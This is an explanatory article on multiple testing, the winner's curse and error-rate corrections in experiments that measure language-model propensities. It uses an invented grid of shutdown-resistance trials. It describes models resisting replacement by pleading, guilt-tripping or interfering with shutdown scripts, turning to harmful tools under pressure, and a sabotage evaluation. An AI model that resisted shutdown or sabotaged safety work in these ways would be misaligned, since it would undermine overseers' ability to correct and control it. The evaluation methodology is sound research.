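# Multiple comparisons and forking paths in experiments on language-model behaviour

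## What experiments on model behaviour measure, and how their grids arise

The multiple comparisons problem is that the more statistical tests a study runs, the more likely it is that at least one will show an effect that does not exist. The related problem of forking paths can occur even when the published study contains a single test. Researchers can design and analyse almost any study in many defensible ways but publish only one, and if the data influenced which one, a chance pattern can be mistaken for a real effect. Psychologists and medical researchers have argued over both problems for decades. Both now arise in experiments on language models (programs that produce text, and increasingly operate software, in response to text they receive), because researchers study how models tend to behave by running many models through many situations and comparing the results.

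These experiments measure a propensity, meaning how often a model does something in a given situation when it could do otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model that never disables its own shutdown script might be disinclined to, or might not know how, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists confusion between propensity and capability as a common weakness of propensity tests. Scale AI's *PropensityBench* (2025) reduces this confusion by giving the model two tools designed to serve the task equally well, one safe and one harmful. The safe tool then keeps returning errors, and the score is the share of scenarios in which the model turns to the harmful one. According to CSET, a technology-policy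 centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice has AI providers examine their models' propensities as well as their capabilities when they look for systemic risks.

A typical study measures shutdown acceptance, which means that a model lets people switch it off or replace it once it learns of the plan. A model resists if it argues against the decision, stalls or interferes with the shutdown mechanism. Resistance is rarer than acceptance, so it is convenient to count.

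### From a single run to a rate

An experimenter starts with a scenario, which is the situation the model meets. For example, an assistant sorting office email finds a message announcing its replacement on Friday. A system prompt comes before the scenario and gives the deployer's standing instructions, such as to finish every task or to defer to staff. Each run, or trial, produces one transcript of what the model wrote and did. Models ordinarily pick each successive word fragment partly at random, so fifty runs on identical text yield fifty different transcripts, and the model may resist replacement in some and comply in the rest. A cell is one combination of model, system prompt and scenario, run many times. The cell's rate is the share of its runs that show the behaviour being studied.

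The usual statistical approach treats each outcome as the toss of a weighted coin, with an underlying rate that nobody observes directly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes this approach for benchmark questions. A model with an underlying rate of 10% will resist in 5 of 50 runs on average, but 2 or 8 would not be surprising.

An experiment also needs a scoring rule to decide which transcripts count as showing the behaviour. When there are thousands of transcripts, researchers often apply the rule with a judge model, a second language model given written instructions. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, used judge models in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They gave the judges a description of the specific act to look for, checked the results against their own readings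 of transcripts, and revised the description until misclassifications were rare.

Even a carefully worded measure leaves open which responses count as resistance. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), the judge is instructed to give full marks for committed resistance, such as pleading against the shutdown or trying to make the user feel guilty, half marks for clear but qualified resistance, and none for a cooperative offer to finish tasks or export data. An experimenter could count only the committed cases or include the qualified ones. A rule based on actions would classify the same transcripts differently. In one experiment that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses, a model resisted if it managed to keep answering questions after a script should have switched it off, so a complaint followed by compliance would not have counted.

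### Two models compared by hand

Suppose a team runs two models, A and B, 50 times each through the same system prompt and scenario.

| | Resisted | Did not resist | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Model B | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A resisted in 12% of its runs and B in none. The null hypothesis is that the two have the same underlying rate and that the gap is luck. If so, the six resisting transcripts could have fallen anywhere among the 100 runs, and the probability that all six fell to A is easy to work out. The first had 50 chances in 100 of belonging to A, the second 49 in the remaining 99, and so on:

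50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96 × 45/95 ≈ 0.013

All six falling to B would have been just as extreme, so the p-value is twice that figure, or about 0.027. This procedure is Fisher's exact test.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define a p-value as the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. The calculation assumes that A and B are alike, so the p-value can't be the probability that they are. Greenland and colleagues stress that the calculation also assumes nobody used the results to decide which analysis to present, which readers tend to overlook. If the team looked at many pairs of models and reported A and B because they differed most, 0.027 no longer describes how often chance alone would lead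 to such a report.

Researchers usually compare the p-value with a significance level, a cut-off that they should fix before seeing the data and that is conventionally 0.05. They call the difference statistically significant if the p-value is at or below the cut-off. If A had resisted five times instead of six, the p-value would have been 0.056, which is above the cut-off. Whether the difference is significant therefore depends on a single transcript, which could easily be one that the strict rule excludes and the broad rule counts.

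A false positive is a significant result when the underlying rates are equal. With a cut-off of 0.05, the exact test produces a false positive in at most 5% of comparisons where no difference exists. That percentage describes the test over many uses, not the chance that this particular finding about A and B is wrong. A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability, calculated before the study, that it will detect a difference of a stated size. With 50 runs each, power is low even for a fivefold difference. If A's underlying rate were 10% and B's 2%, the test would give a significant result in only about 19% of experiments.

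A confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well. If the method's assumptions hold, about 95% of the 95% intervals it produces over many studies will contain the true value. By Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, A's interval runs from 5.6% to 23.8% and B's from zero to 7.1%. These intervals overlap even though the test found a significant difference. The two results are compatible, and Greenland and colleagues list the belief that overlapping intervals rule out a significant difference as a common error. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with p-values, though many still overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

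### Why one prompt or one model is not enough

The comparison of A and B holds for one system prompt and one scenario, and there is good evidence that such results generalize poorly. In *PropensityBench*, Scale AI gave the harmful tool a neutral name instead of one that made the harm obvious. The tool's function stayed the same, but the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini used it under pressure rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

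The choice of questions can matter as much as their wording. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) revisits a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues on models made misaligned by fine-tuning. The misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that the experimenters picked afterwards for the interesting behaviour they showed, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Small changes to prompts also affect results on capability benchmarks. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to benchmark questions, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, that left the right answer the same. A single such edit changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. That figure does not carry over to propensities, because these questions had correct answers, but it would be odd if the tendency to resist shutdown were steadier than the ability to answer a multiple-choice question.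 *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends treating a model's results as a distribution over equivalent wordings, which in practice means running several wordings. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so, as they acknowledge, they cannot separate the effect of rewording from the randomness of sampling. The fifty runs per cell are meant to separate the two.

Besides testing robustness, varying the situation helps to explain a model's behaviour, because the rate of a behaviour in a single scenario fits too many explanations. If a model resists shutdown in a scenario that researchers built to provoke resistance, Järviniemi and colleagues point out, it may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or the scenario may be the sort of text that can push a model into almost any behaviour. Running the scenario with and without a threat to the model helps to tell these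 apart. Their study varied 12 such features, including threats to the model, conflicts of goals and the calendar date, in 11 environments with 23 models. The listed values of these features give more than seven million combinations per environment, so the team drew combinations at random, collected 628,653 samples, and estimated the effect of each feature with a regression.

Even a design this large measures behaviour only in the situations it includes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe that a pooled propensity score depends on the mix of situations in it. A team that adds five hostile scenarios will therefore report a worse score for the same model.

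### A grid of 120 cells

In an invented example, a team tests 6 models with 4 system prompts in 5 scenarios, which makes 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 cells. With 50 runs in each cell, the team collects 6,000 transcripts, and a judge model scores every transcript twice, once by a strict rule and once by a broad one. This design is modest by current standards. *PropensityBench* has 979 scenarios, each under six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks.

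Six models form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. The team can compare every pair in each of the 20 combinations of system prompt and scenario, which gives 15 × 20 = 300 tests, each using a table like the one for A and B. Using both scoring rules doubles the number to 600, but the second 300 tests reuse the same transcripts, so they add much less information than 300 tests on new transcripts would. Comparing system prompts would add another 180 tests under each rule, because there are six pairs of prompts for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

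All 600 comparisons matter even if a researcher tests only the widest gap between two models, because scanning the table of rates to find that gap means comparing them all by eye.

### When the behaviour is rare

Models seldom do the things that worry safety researchers most. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no cases in the first versions of their environments. Even after they reworked the environments to elicit the behaviour, many pairings of model and environment still produced none.

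If every model in the invented grid resists shutdown at an underlying rate of 2%, whatever the prompt or scenario, about 44 of the 120 cells will show no resistance, and about two will show four or more cases, an apparent rate of at least 8%. Some cells will look safe and others dangerous, but the differences will all be sampling noise.

The textbook interval for a proportion takes its width from the observed rate, so for 0 cases in 50 it has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never resists. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one instead. They also found that the textbook interval does poorly even at rates away from zero. In their simulations with 100 observations per data set, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

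Fisher's test does not have this fault, but it becomes very conservative. If one model shows no cases, another must show at least six in 50 for the difference to be significant, and two models that both resist 2% of the time will differ significantly in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. The test therefore has little power. To detect the difference between 2% and 10% four times out of five, the team would need about 160 runs per cell, more than three times its budget. It may be tempted to pool cells instead, or to rewrite the scenario until the behaviour appears.

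Judge errors also matter more when true cases are rare. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), judge models scored transcripts from 297 scenarios and flagged some unprompted sabotage. Staff then read the flagged transcripts and attributed every case to judge error. In the invented grid, a judge that wrongly flags one compliant transcript in fifty would add about 120 false cases, as many as a real resistance rate of 2% would produce.

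## How many tests turn chance into findings

Suppose that all six models in the invented grid resist shutdown equally often, so that every significant difference between them is a false positive. One test with a cut-off of 0.05 comes out clear with a probability of at least 0.95. If it is exactly 0.95, two tests on separate transcripts both come out clear with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and m independent tests all come out clear with probability 0.95^m. Any other outcome includes at least one false positive. With α for the significance level,

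P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − α)^m

*Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data* works through the case of ten tests. If the tests are independent, every null hypothesis is true and α is 0.05, the probability of at least one false positive is 0.40. Under the same null hypotheses, each test adds α to the expected number of false positives, so m tests produce mα on average over many repetitions of the whole study.

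| Independent tests, α = 0.05 | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 15 | 54% | 0.75 |
| 60 | 95% | 3 |
| 300 | over 99.99% | 15 |

The last row matches the team's 300 comparisons between models. Past about 60 tests, at least one false positive is close to certain, so the middle column stops being informative. The expected number of false positives keeps growing, and readers can use it to judge how many of the reported differences to distrust.

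### Tests that share transcripts

The tests in the grid are not independent. Within one combination of prompt and scenario, each model takes part in five of the 15 comparisons, and all five use the same 50 transcripts of that model. If model A resists unusually often by luck, it may differ significantly from several other models at once. False positives therefore cluster, and more repetitions of the experiment contain none than if the tests were independent. This is why Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found at least one false positive in 19% of simulated comparisons of four equal models, whereas six independent tests would give 26%.

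Correlation between tests does not change the expected number of false positives. If ten tests are exact copies of one another, all ten give false positives in 5% of repetitions, and none does in the rest. The chance of at least one false positive is then 5%, compared with 40% for ten independent tests. The expected number is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in both cases, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages however the parts are related. Similarly, if the team's strict and broad scoring rules classified every transcript alike, going from 300 tests to 600 would double the expected number of false positives from 15 to 30 without changing the chance of at least one.

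Clumps of false positives can mislead readers who take several significant results as support for one another. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, tested simulated data and real biological data with shuffled labels, so that no true difference remained. Even with a standard correction for multiple testing, the few data sets that gave any false findings sometimes gave a great many. About 96% of the shuffled metabolite data sets gave none, but in some of the others as many as 85% of the measured features appeared to differ. So five significant differences between model A and five other models, all under the same prompt in the same scenario, may come from a single unlucky batch of 50 transcripts from model A.

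### Small counts keep exact tests below 5%

The formula also assumes that each test has exactly a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance is lower with Fisher's exact test, because transcripts come in whole numbers and only certain p-values are possible. If two cells contain six resisting transcripts in total, the p-value is 0.027 when all six belong to one model and about 0.20 when they split five to one. No p-value between those two is possible, so the chance of a false positive given six resisting transcripts is 2.7%. Given five or fewer, it is zero. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes the low error rate of Fisher's test mainly to this discreteness. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the corresponding exact test for paired data often had an error rate of half the nominal level or lower.

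With 50 runs per cell, two models that both resist 10% of the time differ significantly in about 1.8% of exact tests at the 0.05 level. If both resist 2% of the time, they almost never do. The expected number of false positives in 300 tests is therefore about five at the 10% rate and about 0.1 at the 2% rate. Multiplying the number of tests by the significance level gives 15, which is an upper bound on the expected number when the test is exact.

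A common response is to use the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed table. This would cut the p-value of a five-to-nothing split from 0.056 to 0.028. It no longer guarantees that the error rate stays under 5%, although *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the error rate of the mid-p McNemar test never exceeded 5% in 9,595 scenarios.

None of this protects a reader who skips the tests and looks at the rates.

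### The highest rate in the grid

When every cell has a true rate of 2%, about two of the 120 still show 8% or more. In 50 runs, a cell shows no resistance with probability 0.364, one case with probability 0.372, two with 0.186 and three with 0.061. These add up to 0.982, which leaves about 1.8% for four or more cases. Each cell has its own transcripts, so here independence is a fair assumption, and the chance that at least one of the 120 reaches 8% is

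1 − (1 − 0.0178)^120 ≈ 0.88

The highest cell in such a grid has an average observed rate of 8.5%, more than four times its true rate of 2%, and in about a third of grids it reaches 10% or more. Testing a cell with four cases against the known 2% background rate, without correcting for the other 119 cells, would give a p-value of 0.018.

Picking the cell with the highest rate leads to the overstatement. Each measured rate is the true rate plus some luck, which tends to average out across all the cells, but the top cell is likely to be one where luck pushed the rate up. If the team ran that cell another 50 times, it should expect one case, not four. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the cells at the bottom of the table look safest partly because luck pushed their rates down.

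Real differences between cells reduce the inflation without removing it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that keep the best-measured of several candidate changes. It derives that the winner's true lead over the mean is, on average, its measured lead multiplied by the share of the variance in measured values that comes from real differences. If the cells of a grid average 10%, the top cell measures 26%, and half the variance is sampling noise, the best estimate of the top cell's true value is about 18%.

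In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much public rankings of language models inflate the top score. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. That is small compared with the inflation in the invented grid, but larger than seven of the 13 improvements to the benchmark's record in 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates for the top model ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top score was off by an average of 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after it.

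A team measuring propensities could use the same check, using the first 25 runs to pick the most alarming cell and the other 25 to estimate its rate. More runs also reduce the inflation, but among models of equal ability it shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many.

Choosing results because they are significant also exaggerates effects. With 50 transcripts per model, a gap must be at least six transcripts, or 12 percentage points, to be significant. If model A resists 10% of the time and model B 2%, the true gap is eight points, so every significant result in A's direction exaggerates it by at least half. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) simulated experiments with a power of 0.22 and found that the significant ones put the effect at about 1.8 times its true size.

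Judge models are open to the same bias. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a researcher who tries several prompts on one set of labelled texts and keeps the one that agrees best with the labels will overestimate that prompt's performance. A team that chooses its judge's instructions this way needs a second set of hand-labelled transcripts to measure the judge's error rate. If a team keeps scenarios because they gave high rates, those rates are inflated too.

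### Claims of occurrence, difference and absence

How much the size of the grid matters depends on what the team wants to claim.

One genuine case is enough to show that a model sometimes resists shutdown, whether it turned up in the first transcript or the six-thousandth, so correcting for the number of cells would be a mistake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a related point about harmful outputs. A reproduced case is evidence that a model can produce the output, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the procedure raises false alarms. A test that finds no such output is almost uninformative about whether the model can produce it.

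A judge that wrongly flags just 0.1% of 6,000 compliant transcripts produces about six false alarms, probably in six different cells, and has a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. A flag whose transcript nobody has read is therefore very poor evidence that the behaviour occurs. Suppose the grid also contains six genuine cases and the judge catches 80% of them. The team then sees about five genuine flags and six false ones. Colquhoun describes the same problem in medical screening. If 1% of the people screened have dementia, and a test detects 80% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people, 86% of its positive results are false.

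The remedy is to read the flagged transcripts, as UK AISI's staff did in their sabotage evaluation. Reading eleven takes an afternoon. Rerunning the cell is less decisive. If the behaviour's true rate in a cell is 2%, 36% of fresh batches of 50 will contain no instances of it, so a failure to reproduce the behaviour does not refute a transcript that plainly shows it.

A claim that one cell exceeds another can be wrong even when every transcript has the right label, because luck can create the gap. The p-value of 0.027 for A and B stands if the team chose that pair before seeing the results. If the team picked the widest gap among the 15 pairs, the chance of finding a p-value that small among them could be as high as 15 × 0.027, or about 40%, even if all six models were alike. *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how models adapt to a user's state, has a real example with similar counts.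 Responses failed a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases under an added policy, against 1 of 72 without it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.116 for this sixfold difference, and adjusting for the other safety comparisons raises it to 0.579. *PresenceBench* reports the imbalance as a hypothesis for later work, which seems right for counts this small.

Claims of absence are the hardest to support because no number of clean runs can show that a rate is zero. Clean runs can only show that the rate is probably low. If the true rate is p, the probability that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound, which is close to 3/n (the rule of three). Zero cases in 500 runs gives a bound of about 0.6%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits such bounds to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

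With 20 cells, the team can divide the 5% risk of error equally among them, allowing 0.25% for each. Solving (1 − p)^500 = 0.0025 gives a bound of about 1.2% per cell, and the team can be 95% confident that all 20 bounds hold.

| Runs per cell, all clean | Upper bound for one cell | For each of 20 cells jointly | For each of 120 cells jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.3% | 14.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

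The joint bound matters most when only some cells show no failures and the team names those cells as safe. If all 20 cells had a true failure rate of 0.6%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed no failures in its 500 runs, and the team would be wrong to announce that this cell's rate was lower. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that the same structure arises in reliability engineering and safety certification, where people monitor many possible failures and never see most of them.

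The exception is when the team decided in advance to claim safety only if all 20 cells were clean. The narrower bound of 0.6% is then enough to claim that no cell's rate exceeds 0.6%, because any cell with a higher rate would show at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

If all 6,000 transcripts in the invented grid were clean, pooling them would give a tighter upper bound of 0.05%, but only on the average rate across the 120 cells. A single cell's rate could still be far higher. All these bounds cover only the cases the judge detects. If the judge catches only 80% of real cases, a bound of 0.6% on flagged cases becomes 0.75% on real ones.

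When a behaviour is very rare, observing no cases of it barely helps distinguish between hypotheses about its rate. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, using 520 prompts. Observing no harm is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result is strong evidence for the lower rate, and stronger than a single observed harm would be for either. Kaur's calculations assume roughly independent trials, which a set of near-identical prompts would not provide.

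A non-significant difference does not rule out a large effect. Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, criticises a drug trial that reported no increase in serious bleeding for one group of patients. The estimated risk was slightly lower on the drug, but the 95% interval ran from 0.40 to 1.87 times the risk on placebo, so it included a large increase. Schmidt recommends deciding how large an effect would be tolerable and checking whether the interval excludes anything worse. Researchers testing for shutdown resistance would therefore set a tolerable rate before collecting the data and run enough trials for the interval's upper bound to fall below it.

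### What a list of significant results is worth

Most grids contain some real differences, so a list of significant results will mix true and false findings. The 5% error rate is not the share of false findings in that list, because it applies only to comparisons where no difference exists.

Suppose that 30 of the 300 comparisons involve real differences and that each test has 50% power. The team finds about 15 of the 30. The other 270 comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, so they produce 13.5 on average. Nearly half of the significant results are therefore false positives.

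| Power | True findings | False findings | Share of the list that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 13.5 | 36% |
| 50% | 15 | 13.5 | 47% |
| 20% | 6 | 13.5 | 69% |

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula. If R is the ratio of real effects to absent ones among the relationships tested,

share of findings that are true = power × R / (power × R + α)

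Here R is 30/270, and the formula gives 53%. The share falls as a field tests more relationships with less reason to expect them. If the team added its 180 comparisons of system prompts and none of them involved a real difference, the list would gain nine false findings. Where real effects are common, few significant results are false. Colquhoun calculates that if half of all tests involve a real effect and power is about 80%, only 6% of significant results are false.

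Fisher's test is conservative, which lowers power as well as the false-positive rate, so using it does not make the list reliable. Suppose the 30 real differences are between rates of 10% and 2%, where power is 19%, and the models in the other 270 pairs both resist 10% of the time. The team would find about six true differences and five false ones, so the list would be much shorter but almost half of it would still be false.

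R is unknown in a real study, but the number of significant results is some evidence about it. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tested 60 associations between kinds of prompt edit and changes in performance on groups of tasks. Eleven were significant at the 0.05 level, compared with an average of three expected by chance alone. This suggests that some of the associations are real, though eleven is less surprising than it would be if the tests were independent, because false positives in related tests tend to occur together. The count doesn't show which associations are real, and only two remained significant after the study's correction for multiple testing.

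Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect but object that Ioannidis's model severely understates how much evidence a study can provide. The formula above uses only whether a result passed the cut-off, so it treats a p-value of 0.0001 like one of 0.049. Findings that pass the same cut-off can deserve very different degrees of trust, as Colquhoun's simulations show. When 90% of tests involved no real effect, 76% of the results with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 were false, compared with 36% of significant results overall.

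Repeating the significant comparisons on fresh transcripts separates true findings from false ones better than arguing over R. At 50% power, seven or eight of the 15 true findings in the example would be significant again, along with fewer than one of the 13.5 false ones. About 8% of the results significant both times would then be false, compared with 47% of those significant the first time. The repeat requires at most about 57 cells, less than half of the original grid. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argue for replication on these grounds in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, and cite a survey in which only six of 166 repeatedly studied links between genes and common diseases replicated consistently.

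Repeating the cells also eliminates half of the real differences, unless the team runs each repeated cell more than 50 times. Fresh runs don't remove systematic errors either. If the judge misclassifies one model's polite objections as resistance, it will do so again in the new runs.

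## Family-wise error and the false discovery rate

Rerunning cells takes time and money, so a team usually has to judge its first results before deciding what to repeat. Corrections for multiple testing need only those first results. They lower the p-value threshold for significance, and lower it further when there are more comparisons. The common corrections limit either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, and the two guarantees are quite different.

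### What each rate promises

Suppose a family contains m tests. Let R be the number of significant results and V the number of those that are false positives. The team can count R but never learns V. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false positives among the significant results instead:

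FDR = E(V/R), counting V/R as 0 when R = 0

If a team holds the family-wise error rate at 5% and repeats its whole study many times, at most 5% of the repetitions will contain any false positives. The 5% limit also applies to each test separately. As *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points out, a single test can't produce false positives more often than the family that contains it.

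A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over repetitions of an experiment, so it doesn't limit the share of false findings in any single list. Suppose that 90 of 100 repetitions yield 20 true findings each, and the other ten yield lists of 20 in which half the findings are false. The average share of false findings is 5%, but a team with one of the ten bad lists has ten false findings when it might expect one. Kanduri and colleagues found that false findings bunched together in a similar way in shuffled metabolite data. The 5% also doesn't apply to each finding on a list, because a result that barely qualified is more likely to be false than the one at the top.

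Benjamini and Hochberg explain why no procedure can control the proportion of false discoveries in every list of reported effects. If none of the tested effects exists, every reported effect is false, whatever the cut-off, so a procedure can only make it rare to report any. In that case, a false discovery rate of 5% means that 95% of studies report no effects and 5% report only false ones, which is the same as a family-wise error rate of 5%.

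The false discovery rate is never higher than the family-wise error rate, so any procedure that holds the family-wise error rate at 5% also holds the false discovery rate at 5% or less. When some effects are real, the false discovery rate is usually lower, because a single false positive among many true findings counts as a full family-wise error but is only a small share of the findings. A procedure that holds the false discovery rate at 5% may therefore let the family-wise error rate rise above 5%.

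Some procedures limit the family-wise error rate only when every null hypothesis in the family is true, which statisticians call weak control. Strong control limits the rate for any mix of true and false null hypotheses. Most grids of model comparisons contain some real differences, so a team needs strong control to claim that particular pairs of models differ.

### Four corrections applied to ten p-values

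Suppose the team planned ten comparisons and obtained these p-values, in order of size:

0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.018, 0.028, 0.045, 0.20, 0.45, 0.80

Seven are below 0.05, so a team that made no correction would report seven differences.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a cut-off of 0.05/10 = 0.005. Two of the ten p-values are below this cut-off. The correction relies on Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If each of ten tests has at most a 0.5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 5%, however closely the tests are related. When the tests are independent, the correction is only slightly stricter than necessary, since the exact cut-off would be 0.0051.

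Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that a team can report more findings without weakening the guarantee. His procedure first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10. If that passes, it compares the next with 0.05/9, the one after that with 0.05/8, and so on until one fails. Here 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 pass. The fourth, 0.012, exceeds 0.05/7 = 0.0071, so the procedure stops with three findings.

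The divisor can shrink because only true null hypotheses can produce false positives. Suppose there are k true nulls. By Boole's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that all their p-values exceed 0.05/k. In that case, if the procedure reaches a true null, all k remain untested, so the divisor is at least k and the cut-off is at most 0.05/k. The p-value exceeds the cut-off, and the procedure stops before rejecting any true null. This argument holds however the p-values depend on one another.

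Holm illustrates the gain with ten independent tests, of which four involve no effect, four a very large effect and two a moderate one. Bonferroni's method detects both moderate effects with probability 0.439, and Holm's with probability 0.565. Holm recommended his procedure wherever researchers use Bonferroni's, and there seems to be little reason not to use it when the aim is to test hypotheses. But it does not produce narrower confidence intervals, so a team that wants upper bounds on 20 cells at once still has to divide the 5% by 20.

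Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure limits the false discovery rate. It compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with (i/m) × 0.05, so the thresholds here rise in steps of 0.005. The team finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value. The sixth p-value, 0.028, is below its threshold of 0.030, but the seventh, 0.045, is above its threshold of 0.035, so the team reports six results. If the fifth had been 0.027, above its threshold of 0.025, the team would still have reported it because the sixth met its threshold.

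Benjamini and Hochberg also describe the procedure in a way that makes its logic clearer. With a cut-off of t, ten tests produce at most 10t false positives on average. Dividing 10t by the number of results that pass the cut-off gives a rough upper estimate of the share of them that are false. The procedure picks the longest list of results for which this estimate is at most 5%. A cut-off of 0.028 gives 0.28/6, or 4.7%, which is within the limit, but a cut-off of 0.045 gives 0.45/7, or 6.4%, which is too high.

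Their proof assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high test statistic for any true null hypothesis must not make high statistics elsewhere in the family less likely. One-sided comparisons of several new models with a single baseline meet this condition when the estimates are approximately normal. The result also holds for tests with few possible p-values, such as Fisher's exact test, because their false-positive rates never exceed the nominal level.

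Comparing every model with every other does not satisfy the condition. If model B resists unusually often by luck, B looks worse than A, while C looks better than B. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite simulations in which the original procedure still worked for all pairs, but they had no proof and left the question open. For cases like this they offer a version valid under any dependence. It divides the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests, and then applies the same steps. Only the smallest p-value in the list then passes.

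| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
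| 7 | 0.045 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |
| Findings | 7 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Benjamini and Yekutieli's version gives the shortest list, even though it limits the more lenient error rate. Holm's procedure also works under any dependence, and because it limits family-wise error, it limits the false discovery rate too. A team with ten tests and no idea how they are related would therefore do better with Holm, whichever rate it cares about. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version can do better in large families with many real effects. With 300 tests, its thresholds are higher than Holm's from about the seventh finding on. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the adjustment as usually unnecessary and too conservative.

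### Corrections that use the structure of the data

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods are valid however the tests depend on each other, because they allow for the worst case. When tests overlap heavily, the methods are much stricter than necessary and lose power. Tukey's test and permutation methods avoid some of this loss, but they need more than a list of p-values.

Tukey's test compares every pair in a set of averages. Its cut-off is based on how large the gap between the highest and lowest averages tends to be by chance when all the true averages are equal. No other gap can be larger, so one cut-off covers all pairs. With six models and large samples, two averages must differ by 2.85 standard errors to be significant, compared with 2.94 under Bonferroni's correction for 15 pairs and 1.96 for a single uncorrected test.

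The small gain of Tukey's test over Bonferroni depends on strong assumptions. The test controls the family-wise error rate exactly only if the models have equally many observations, with independent errors of equal variance. Resistance rates violate the equal-variance assumption whenever the models differ, since the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), which is more than four times as large at a rate of 10% as at 2%. The test therefore suits average scores on a long benchmark better than small counts of resisting transcripts.

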